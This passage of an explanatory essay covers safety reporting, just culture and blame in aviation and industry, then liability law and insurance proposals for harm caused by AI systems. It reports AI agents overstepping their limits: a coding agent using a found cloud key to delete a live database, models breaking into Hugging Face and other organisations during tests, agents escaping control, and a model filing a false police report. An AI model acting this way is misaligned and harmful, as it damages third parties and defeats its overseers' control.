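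The United States had built a protected reporting scheme much earlier, after a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The FAA began collecting reports in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf.

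NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots who have committed another violation in the past five years. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

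### When the company wants to keep quiet

Protecting individuals does not help if the company itself prefers not to report. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, studied a French chemical plant with about 350 employees and an excellent record. A stirrer failed there twice, once because of a power cut and once because of a software fault, and each time the reaction ran out of control. A catch tank and a gas filter contained nearly all of the material. Managers recorded both incidents and told the American parent company but did not tell the French inspectors, although the law required it.

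The plant's safety manager gave two reasons for not reporting. The company's rules called only for internal reports, and inspectors had stopped production at a sister plant after it reported an incident. That stoppage happened after the managers had kept quiet, so it cannot have been their original reason, but it shows what they feared. Etienne also thought they wanted to protect the plant's reputation for safety. The fine for not reporting, at least €1,500, seems to have mattered very little.

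Suppose managers see a 20% chance that a report will lead to a shutdown costing €500,000. Reporting has an expected cost of €100,000, and a small fine for not reporting, which they will probably never pay, does little to offset it. Immunity for the person who signs the report would not change this calculation. Etienne recommended that companies write the duty to report to regulators into their own standards, which the plant's staff took much more seriously than the state's rules.

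The interviews covered one plant and took place months after the incidents. But in Etienne's survey of the most hazardous French chemical plants, only 7.9% of those that replied said they would report an incident to inspectors immediately, while 86.8% said they would first assess it internally and then decide.

### Just culture and who draws the line

Protecting everyone from punishment would also protect a drunk pilot or a mechanic who knowingly skips a critical step. The usual compromise, called just culture, protects people who report honest errors but allows punishment for recklessness and deliberate harm. James Reason, the psychologist who developed the idea, wrote in a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network guide that organisations trying it judged only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be blameworthy.

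The guide distinguishes human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violation. A negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed, whereas a reckless person sees the risk and takes it without good reason. Under the guide's version of just culture, an employer disciplines the reckless person but not the negligent one. This is more lenient than civil liability, which makes negligent people or their employers pay.

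Reason's substitution test helps decide doubtful cases. Investigators ask whether another person with similar training might have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent the next one. The test also guards against judging people by results. If two mechanics forget the same bolt and only one of the aircraft crashes, they made the same error, and a company that punishes only the mechanic whose aircraft crashed is punishing him for bad luck.

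Someone still has to decide which acts were reckless. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line between reckless and acceptable acts matters more than where it is drawn. An employer may call a shortcut reckless after an accident even though supervisors had tolerated it for years. Colleagues understand the work better but may be too forgiving, and a prosecutor may not accept either judgment. The guide advises organisations to agree on the procedure in advance and to separate the people who analyse reports from those who can punish.

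Managers can't create trust by announcing it. Paylor (2007) quoted an American air traffic executive who praised his organisation's very strong safety culture, and a controllers' union official who said the same organisation had a "blame and punishment culture". Immunity laws don't remove people's fears of looking unprofessional or bringing unwelcome news to their superiors, which also keep them quiet, as Hudson points out in *Drawing the Line*.

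### Blame without power

Threatening a named person who has no budget and cannot stop the work produces no precautions. It may also drive capable people away from the job, and after an accident it gives everyone else an easy explanation. Security chiefs at technology companies often say they are in this position and usually cite two American cases.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements while a federal regulator was investigating an earlier breach. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation the following year, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The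 Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that in March 2026 he asked the justices to hear the case, and they scheduled his request for their 25 June conference.

Tim Brown was the chief information security officer of SolarWinds, a software company whose Orion product hackers had compromised by 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, sued him and the company. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes sweeping allegations about the company's security practices and its disclosures after the breach. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of them but let a narrow fraud claim against Brown continue, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses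 Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The two sides agreed in principle to settle a year later but never completed the settlement, according to the law firm Freshfields.

On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case and gave up the right to bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case, so the outcome gave other security chiefs little guidance.

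Both cases are weak examples of blame without power. Prosecutors accused Sullivan of hiding a breach, not of failing to prevent one, and he could have told the regulator about it. The surviving claim against Brown concerned what the company had told the public about its security. Still, neither case dealt with who had decided how much to spend on security. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's then chief executive, although Sullivan had told him about the breach. Similarly, the only individual defendant in the 737 MAX trial had no control over the aircraft's design budget.

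In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in automated systems, where the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. She compared the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the driver.

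One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where many early accounts blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out, and they took this to mean that the stuck valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators' mistake was serious, but the panel's designers had made it much easier to make.

In a more recent case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB listed her inattention as the main cause, but it also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. A prosecutor found no basis for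 charging the company. Vasquez was at fault, but she could not have restored the braking system or the second crew member.

The remedy is to give the named person authority that matches the blame, as aviation does by choosing an executive who controls the money. Where this is impractical, a company can require whoever refuses a safety request to sign the refusal and give reasons, so that there is a record of who had the power to act.

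### Everyone else stops looking

Even a powerful and conscientious person can miss things, so a company needs other people to keep watching. Suppose five workers notice a leak, and each has a 20% chance of stopping the job. If the company had named one of them safety lead, that person's chance would be 60%.

| Situation | Named worker | Each of the other four | Chance that somebody stops the job |
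|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | – | 20% (all five) | 67% |
| One named, others stay alert | 60% | 20% | 84% |
| One named, others pay less attention | 60% | 5% | 67% |
| One named, others stop looking | 60% | 0% | 60% |

Naming a responsible person helps a great deal if the others stay alert. It doesn't help if they mostly lose interest, and it makes the leak more dangerous if they stop looking altogether.

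Some experimental evidence suggests that people do relax in this way. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to look for faults in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them worked alone, and the others saw boards that a robot had supposedly checked first. Near the end of the task, the robot missed five faults. The people working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, and those with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time looking and examined about as much of each board, so the group with the robot seems to have looked without paying full attention. The task was short and the sample small, and people may treat a robot differently from a named colleague.

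Giving anyone the right to stop work is meant to keep people watching for danger even when someone else is responsible for safety. This right can coexist with having one person in charge. Under the American offshore rule, any worker can stop a dangerous job, but only one person can restart it. Denmark's reporting law has a similar effect, because a controller who sees a problem must report it even if a safety manager is responsible for dealing with it. A right to stop work is weaker than a duty, because a worker who does nothing breaks no rule.

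### People protect themselves

When the SEC sued Brown, industry leaders feared that the lawsuit would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and make security chiefs reluctant to document weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. If a written warning can later help prove that the company misled investors, a security chief has a reason to raise the problem by phone instead. Managers may also protect themselves by sending so many written warnings that one is bound to cover whatever goes wrong, and the serious ones get overlooked.

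*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of psychological research, found that having to justify a decision does not reliably make people think better. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it. Those who have already committed to a decision look for arguments to defend it.

People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out, and it should have a legitimate reason to ask.

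In an experiment by Tetlock (1983), participants read the evidence in a murder case, in different orders, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. So did those who learned only after reading it that they would have to justify their verdict, but those who knew beforehand did not. An inquiry that begins after an accident is therefore too late to improve the original decision, unless the people involved knew beforehand what they would have to explain.

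Judging managers by how they handle risk suits hazardous industries because disasters, like airline crashes, are too rare for a clean record to be good evidence of careful management. A manager who is held accountable only for disasters can therefore neglect the risk and expect to escape blame.

Judging people by their outcomes works better when there are many outcomes to judge. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew with time, though the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge.

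A safety director may never find out whether their decisions were right, whereas forecasters soon do. A maintenance manager can reasonably be judged by how many known defects remain open after a month, but a safety director's handling of a rare explosion has to be judged mainly by the decisions that led up to it. Judging the process can turn into checking paperwork. Asking why a manager rejected a particular warning can help prevent this, because that question is harder to answer with a form than whether a review took place.

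### When naming still helps

Naming a person is most likely to help where a task has no clear owner and the person can either do it or make others do it. Before making decisions, the person should know which ones they will have to explain and to whom. Colleagues should keep their own duty to report and their right to stop the work.

The right penalty depends partly on how easily others can discover a failure. A sensor can show that a ship sailed with its doors open, so a regulator would lose little information by severely penalizing the officer responsible. A controller's lapse of attention may leave no evidence except the controller's own account, which the controller might withhold if the penalty were as severe. Many failures fall between these extremes, and better monitoring makes severe penalties safer to use.

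Concealment deserves different treatment from error. Denmark protects people who report errors and punishes those who do not, which makes honesty the safer choice. Sullivan's conviction could encourage honesty in the same way if security chiefs believe they will not face similar penalties for a breach they disclose promptly. But a penalty for concealment has to exceed what the company saves by keeping quiet, and the French chemical plant's fine was far smaller than that.

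## Who is liable today when an AI system causes harm

Judges and legislators have had decades to settle who is liable for aviation and nuclear accidents, but AI companies are still mostly subject to general laws developed for people and ordinary products. Several companies usually contribute to one AI system, so a victim may first have to find out whose failure caused the harm.

### One deleted database

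In late April 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) was working on a test system at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to a commentator's essay, Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the agent had a login problem, found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. The agent was a coding tool from the company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

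| Party | What it controlled | Whom it could blame |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | How the model behaves by default | Cursor, for the tool's permissions; PocketOS, for the exposed key |
| Company that adapted the model (Cursor) | The tool's instructions and permissions | Anthropic, for the model's behaviour; PocketOS, for the exposed key |
| Deployer (PocketOS) | What the agent could reach | Both suppliers, for an action it had not requested; the cloud provider, for a key that could delete so much |
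| User (whoever set the task) | The wording of the task | The employer, for the set-up; the suppliers, for the action |
| Cloud provider | What each key could delete | PocketOS, for where it kept the key |

These are arguments the parties could make, not ones they have made in court. A judge might accept several of them at once.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain why such arguments are often partly true. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The companies that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they prepare the model for the setting where harm occurs. Users know that setting best but may never hear of weaknesses found earlier in the supply chain. Suppliers may keep a weakness confidential or be unaware of it. Sometimes the danger arises only when somebody combines two companies'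 technologies, each of which looks safe on its own. Similarly, Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in its documents.

Victims may also need different things from different companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a cloud provider might be able to restore the data, but only the developer could retrain the model. Damages compensate the victim, but they help prevent the next accident only if the company that pays can reduce the risk.

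### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks, false information and unemployment. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Experts rated each party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), considering its obligation to act, ability to act and contribution to the harm.

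The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and did the same for governments, regulators and standards bodies as a group. They mostly gave members of the public affected by AI a 2 or 3, and rated users as at most moderately responsible. Infrastructure companies, which supply computing power and data, also received comparatively low ratings. The order was very different for vulnerability, with users and the public scoring 4 or 5 on most risks, developers typically 3 or 4, and infrastructure companies 2.

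Saeri and colleagues conclude that the parties with the most responsibility have too little reason to act on it. A developer that slows down to work on safety loses ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The five rival companies faced the same problem, since precaution cost each of them more than it saved.

The ratings also leave a coordination problem, because developers and governments both received the highest ratings. Even if everyone agrees that both are responsible, a developer can wait for regulation and a government can trust developers to regulate themselves. The ratings don't show who should pay after an accident either. A developer may be best able to prevent a harm that a careless deployer caused, but the study's definition of responsibility combines the ability to prevent harm and the role in causing it into one score.

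### Breaches during tests

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved fewer parties, which makes them a simpler test of the law. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it learned of this only after Hugging Face had raised the alarm. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that another Anthropic model sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police.

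In September, OpenAI said that one of its systems had also penetrated an Australian government system, and later apologised. An Australian official said that liability in such cases must depend on the intent of whoever created or directed the agent, according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express. If intent were the only test, nobody would be liable for most of these incidents, since nobody seems to have intended them.

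OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said logs showed AI systems following the instructions they had received. Both statements can be true because, as Reed and colleagues explain, people set an agent's goal but leave it to choose the means. OpenAI gave its models the goal of scoring well on a test but did not tell them to break into another company to do it.

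A developer that tests its own model fills almost every role in the chain and has no careless customer to blame. Legal experts interviewed for the New York Times report thought this made such cases comparatively clear. An outside testing firm would complicate them, because the developer could say the firm had built an insecure test, and the firm could say the developer had not warned it what the model could do. A contract could settle which of them bears the cost, as BP's promise to Transocean did, but it would not limit what the victim could claim from either.

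### What Hugging Face would have to prove

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do better on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have to pay for the harm even if it had hired, trained and supervised that employee carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule, called vicarious liability, does not cover an AI agent because an AI system is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. It therefore cannot commit a legal wrong for which its owner would be liable.

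Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also considers treating AI systems like employees under the law. Under vicarious liability, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, so the company would probably be liable. But a developer might not be liable if a model pursued a goal it had acquired in training against the developer's wishes, which is the kind of case that worries safety researchers most.

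Without vicarious liability, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Weil thinks its best argument is that OpenAI relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI could reply that researchers learn more from testing a less restricted model and that it took other precautions. Hugging Face would then have to establish what reasonable care requires in such a test, even though the field is new and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

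Negligence also requires that the company could have foreseen the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that this could be hard to prove when a model behaves harmfully in a way nobody has seen before. But each incident makes similar harm easier to foresee, and a developer that runs a similar test after July 2026 will struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable.

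OpenAI has said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Such evidence can help a defendant, as it did at the Herald trial, but common practice does not decide an American negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

In some cases, product liability would let a victim win without proving carelessness, but it fits the Hugging Face incident badly. OpenAI had not released one of the models involved, and Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer using a product. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, which would be an obstacle for PocketOS too.

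Computer-crime law has a different gap because it depends on someone's state of mind. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Some victims can also sue under it, but they too must identify someone with the required state of mind. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* contrasts this with consumer protection law, which makes a company answerable for what its agents do.

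The same gap exists in other criminal law. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle's royal grounds

 in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot had told him that his plan was wise and that he could carry it out. A person who said this could have been guilty of encouraging the crime, but the chatbot could not be, and the judge did not focus on the liability of the company behind it. Krook adds that an agent could hire people online to do parts of a crime without their knowing what they were helping with. Calo described the possible result as "victims without perpetrators".

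### California removes one defence

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes a defence but does not create new grounds for liability. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong. Defendants may still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that they caused it, or argue that somebody else was at fault. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic and Cursor could not avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted alone, but each could still blame the other.

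AB 316 stops a company from using an AI agent's independence as an excuse, but it does not make the company vicariously liable for the agent's actions, as an employer is for an employee's. If the company took reasonable care and sold no defective product, the victim may still get nothing.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

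The directive also addresses some of the difficulties of suing along a supply chain. A victim can sue both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of the AI model inside the product. If several companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

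However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for work, and damage to data that is not used for work at all. A family may be able to claim if a defective AI agent wipes its photographs, but a company cannot claim for the loss of its customer database. PocketOS and Hugging Face therefore could not have claimed under the directive. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of unpredictable models are likely to rely on this defence, although member states may remove it in some cases.

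A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault. It would have given them better access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and allowed courts to presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and others not covered by the product rules must therefore rely on each country's own law.

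### Models that anyone can change

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Suppose an anonymous programmer removes the safeguards from one of these models, and someone else uses the altered version to commit fraud. The developer can say that it released a safer model. The programmer may be impossible to find, and the fraudster may have no money.

Once a developer publishes an open model, it cannot recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. Liability could still influence its decision to publish and the tests it runs beforehand, but the developer could do little to prevent harm later. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw access or fix a fault after the first accident. The experts in the New York Times report thought liability was less clear for open models because other people can change them.

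AB 316 applies to people who modify a model as well as to its original developer, but it has no rule for dividing the blame between them. The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the product, so a consumer may have someone to sue even if the original developer is exempt.

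### Rulings, allegations and inquiries

Courts have decided very little so far. In most of the main cases, the public record consists of one side's allegations and the other's replies.

| Case or inquiry | Main allegation or subject | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI hid ChatGPT's risks and marketed it to children | A federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 |
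| Florida State University shooting suits | ChatGPT helped a gunman | OpenAI renewed its request for dismissal in November 2026 |
| Character AI suit | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | An early ruling let the case proceed; the parties later agreed to settle |
| Eight states against OpenAI | ChatGPT harms children and deceives users | The states sued in October 2026 |
| California against OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading safety claims | The state sued on 16 November 2026 |
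| FTC inquiry | Possible consumer harm from AI companies' conduct | No formal action by 4 November 2026 |

The most useful ruling came in the Character AI case in 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Other judges don't have to follow her reasoning, and no appeals court will review it in that case because the parties settled. Parents have brought similar suits against OpenAI. Courts have not yet resolved whether Section 230, a law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, covers a chatbot's own words.

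OpenAI is contesting the product argument in the Florida State University cases. A gunman killed two people there in April 2025, and survivors and victims' families say that ChatGPT helped him. In October, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for others' criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI has again asked the court to dismiss them, according to a 25 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

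Florida's own suit also grew out of the shooting. The state sued on 1 June, and in September a judge sent the case back to state court, deciding only where it would continue (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI, until the trial ends, from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. Its attorney general argues that he needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, not irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*.

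California's suit is about the test breaches themselves. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

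California is suing under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, so the case does not depend on Hugging Face suing. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would bring only $400,000 in penalties. A court could count far more violations, for instance by including misleading statements, but the court order and the return of profits are probably the larger threat to OpenAI.

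The FTC's inquiry became public on 30 September. The agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and on 26 October it required Anthropic executives to testify. Ferguson's view of developers' responsibility seems to depend on who was using the system. In 2024 he opposed penalising the company Rytr for offering a writing tool that other people could use to produce fake reviews. In the recent incidents, the developers were running the agents themselves.

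Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. California cites incidents the company reported, and Florida's motion quotes a speech in which Altman warned about the technology's risks. This gives other developers a reason to say less. Infobae reports that a federal task force co-chaired by Ferguson has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some earlier reports. Denmark protects pilots and controllers who report incidents, but similar protection for AI developers would be harder to justify because the company reporting an incident may also have chosen to run an unsafe test.

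## Proposals to place AI liability on developers

When an AI agent harms a business, the business usually has to prove that somebody was careless. Weil would remove that burden by making the developers of the most capable models strictly liable. Trout (2024) proposes the same in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, but only for the largest accidents. To deter disasters that would cost more than any company could pay, Weil wants courts to add damages for that risk in smaller cases, whereas Trout wants compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear plant operators.

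### Weil's damages for near misses

American courts already impose strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, because OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless and its models escaped anyway.

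Strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil's example in Noema is an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would add them when an ordinary accident reveals a danger of something much worse.

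Suppose that models break out of tests 100 times for every uninsurable disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. No court could collect $1 trillion after the disaster. If courts instead added $10 billion to the damages for each of the 100 breakouts, developers would face the full expected cost of the disaster before it happened.

Now suppose that a developer worth $50 billion has one such accident a year, which does $10 million of ordinary damage. By the same ratio, the chance of the disaster is 1% a year. A better containment system would halve both risks for $1 billion a year, and would spare society about $5 billion a year in expected harm. Under strict liability alone, the system saves the developer only $255 million a year, nearly all of it from the lower chance of losing the whole company. With the extra damages, it saves more than $5 billion, so the developer buys it. (The exact charge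 would be $9.5 billion, because the developer already stands to lose its own $50 billion in the disaster.)

The charge depends heavily on the ratio of accidents to disasters, which nobody knows. It should be $100 billion if there are ten accidents for each disaster, but $100 million if there are 10,000. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks researchers to help with the groundwork for such calculations.

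A developer could also try to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the danger behind them. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the ordinary accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. In the example, if precautions that cut break-outs by 10% typically cut the risk of disaster by only 5%, the right charge would be about $5 billion, half as much as before. A court would need evidence of how the two reductions compare for each kind of accident, and both sides would have billions of dollars at stake.

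### Would a court award it, and could a developer pay?

Under current law, an American court would almost certainly not award $10 billion for a $10 million loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of nine times the loss would be $90 million, less than 1% of the $10 billion in the example.

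An earlier case helps Weil more. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, and a trillion-dollar disaster would mostly harm such people. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by charging developers a fee for each near miss, though officials would still have to estimate the ratio.

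In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that current law greatly restricts punitive damages. He calls his proposals controversial, but says most objections come from people who doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risks or that the proposals are politically feasible.

Some developers could pay one such award. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) used mid-2025 figures to assess which companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller developers such as Mistral (about $30 million in yearly revenue) and Cohere (about $100 million) probably could not. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, was a doubtful case. In September 2026, however, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

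Repeated awards, however, might lead a developer to abandon the activity altogether. Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations at once, which would cost $30 billion at the rate in the example. Under Weil's theory, abandoning the activity is the right result if the charge is accurate and the activity's benefits are smaller than the harm it risks. But a charge set ten times too high would also stop activities whose benefits exceed the harm they risk.

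### Trout's insured liability for catastrophes

Trout's design covers only "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and leaves ordinary accidents to existing law. A statute might define these occurrences by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the use of biological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure.

The developer would be liable for these events however careful it had been, and most kinds of fault by the victim would not be a defence. Only the developer would be liable, just as channelling makes only the operator liable for a reactor accident, and the law would cap the amount. Trout gives a cap of $200 billion as an example, and argues that a much higher one would reduce AI development without making it more careful.

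Compulsory insurance is meant to correct for developers' optimism as well as their limited ability to pay damages. The companies that most underestimate the risks may move fastest and win the market, a pattern economists call the winner's curse. An insurer that doesn't share their optimism would replace a distant, uncertain loss with a yearly premium.

By 2025 Trout had concluded, to his own surprise, that a shortage of money was not the main problem at the largest developers. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. He thought the bigger problems were the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that safety research and a good industry reputation also benefit rivals that do not contribute to them.

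Trout therefore proposed a narrow requirement that a few frontier developers buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures, because no independent insurer would then examine their work. Trout expected insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and mostly to refuse to sell more than $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer like the nuclear owners' one, and threaten to make commercial insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

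Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although it did not fund the article.

Two billion dollars is only 1% of the $200 billion cap in Trout's proposals, and the $20 billion he treats as the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company is only 10%. For losses beyond that limit, he proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government act as the insurer of last resort, charging developers fees for the risk and spending the money on research to reduce it.

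Trout objects to Weil's plan because smaller accidents linked to the uninsurable disaster may be hard to find. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that liability works poorly for disasters that come without warning. It also works poorly for races between companies, since a company that pushes its rivals to hurry cannot fairly be made to pay for their accidents. Disasters without warning are a problem for Trout's fees too, because a government with no near misses to study would have little basis for setting the fees.

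### What insurers will cover

Until recently, insurers mostly covered AI without intending to, under general policies that did not mention it. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far. The policies were less likely to cover catastrophes, because they almost always excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

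Insurers have since begun to exclude ordinary AI failures too. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions apply to commercial general liability policies, which most businesses hold. Several large insurers filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

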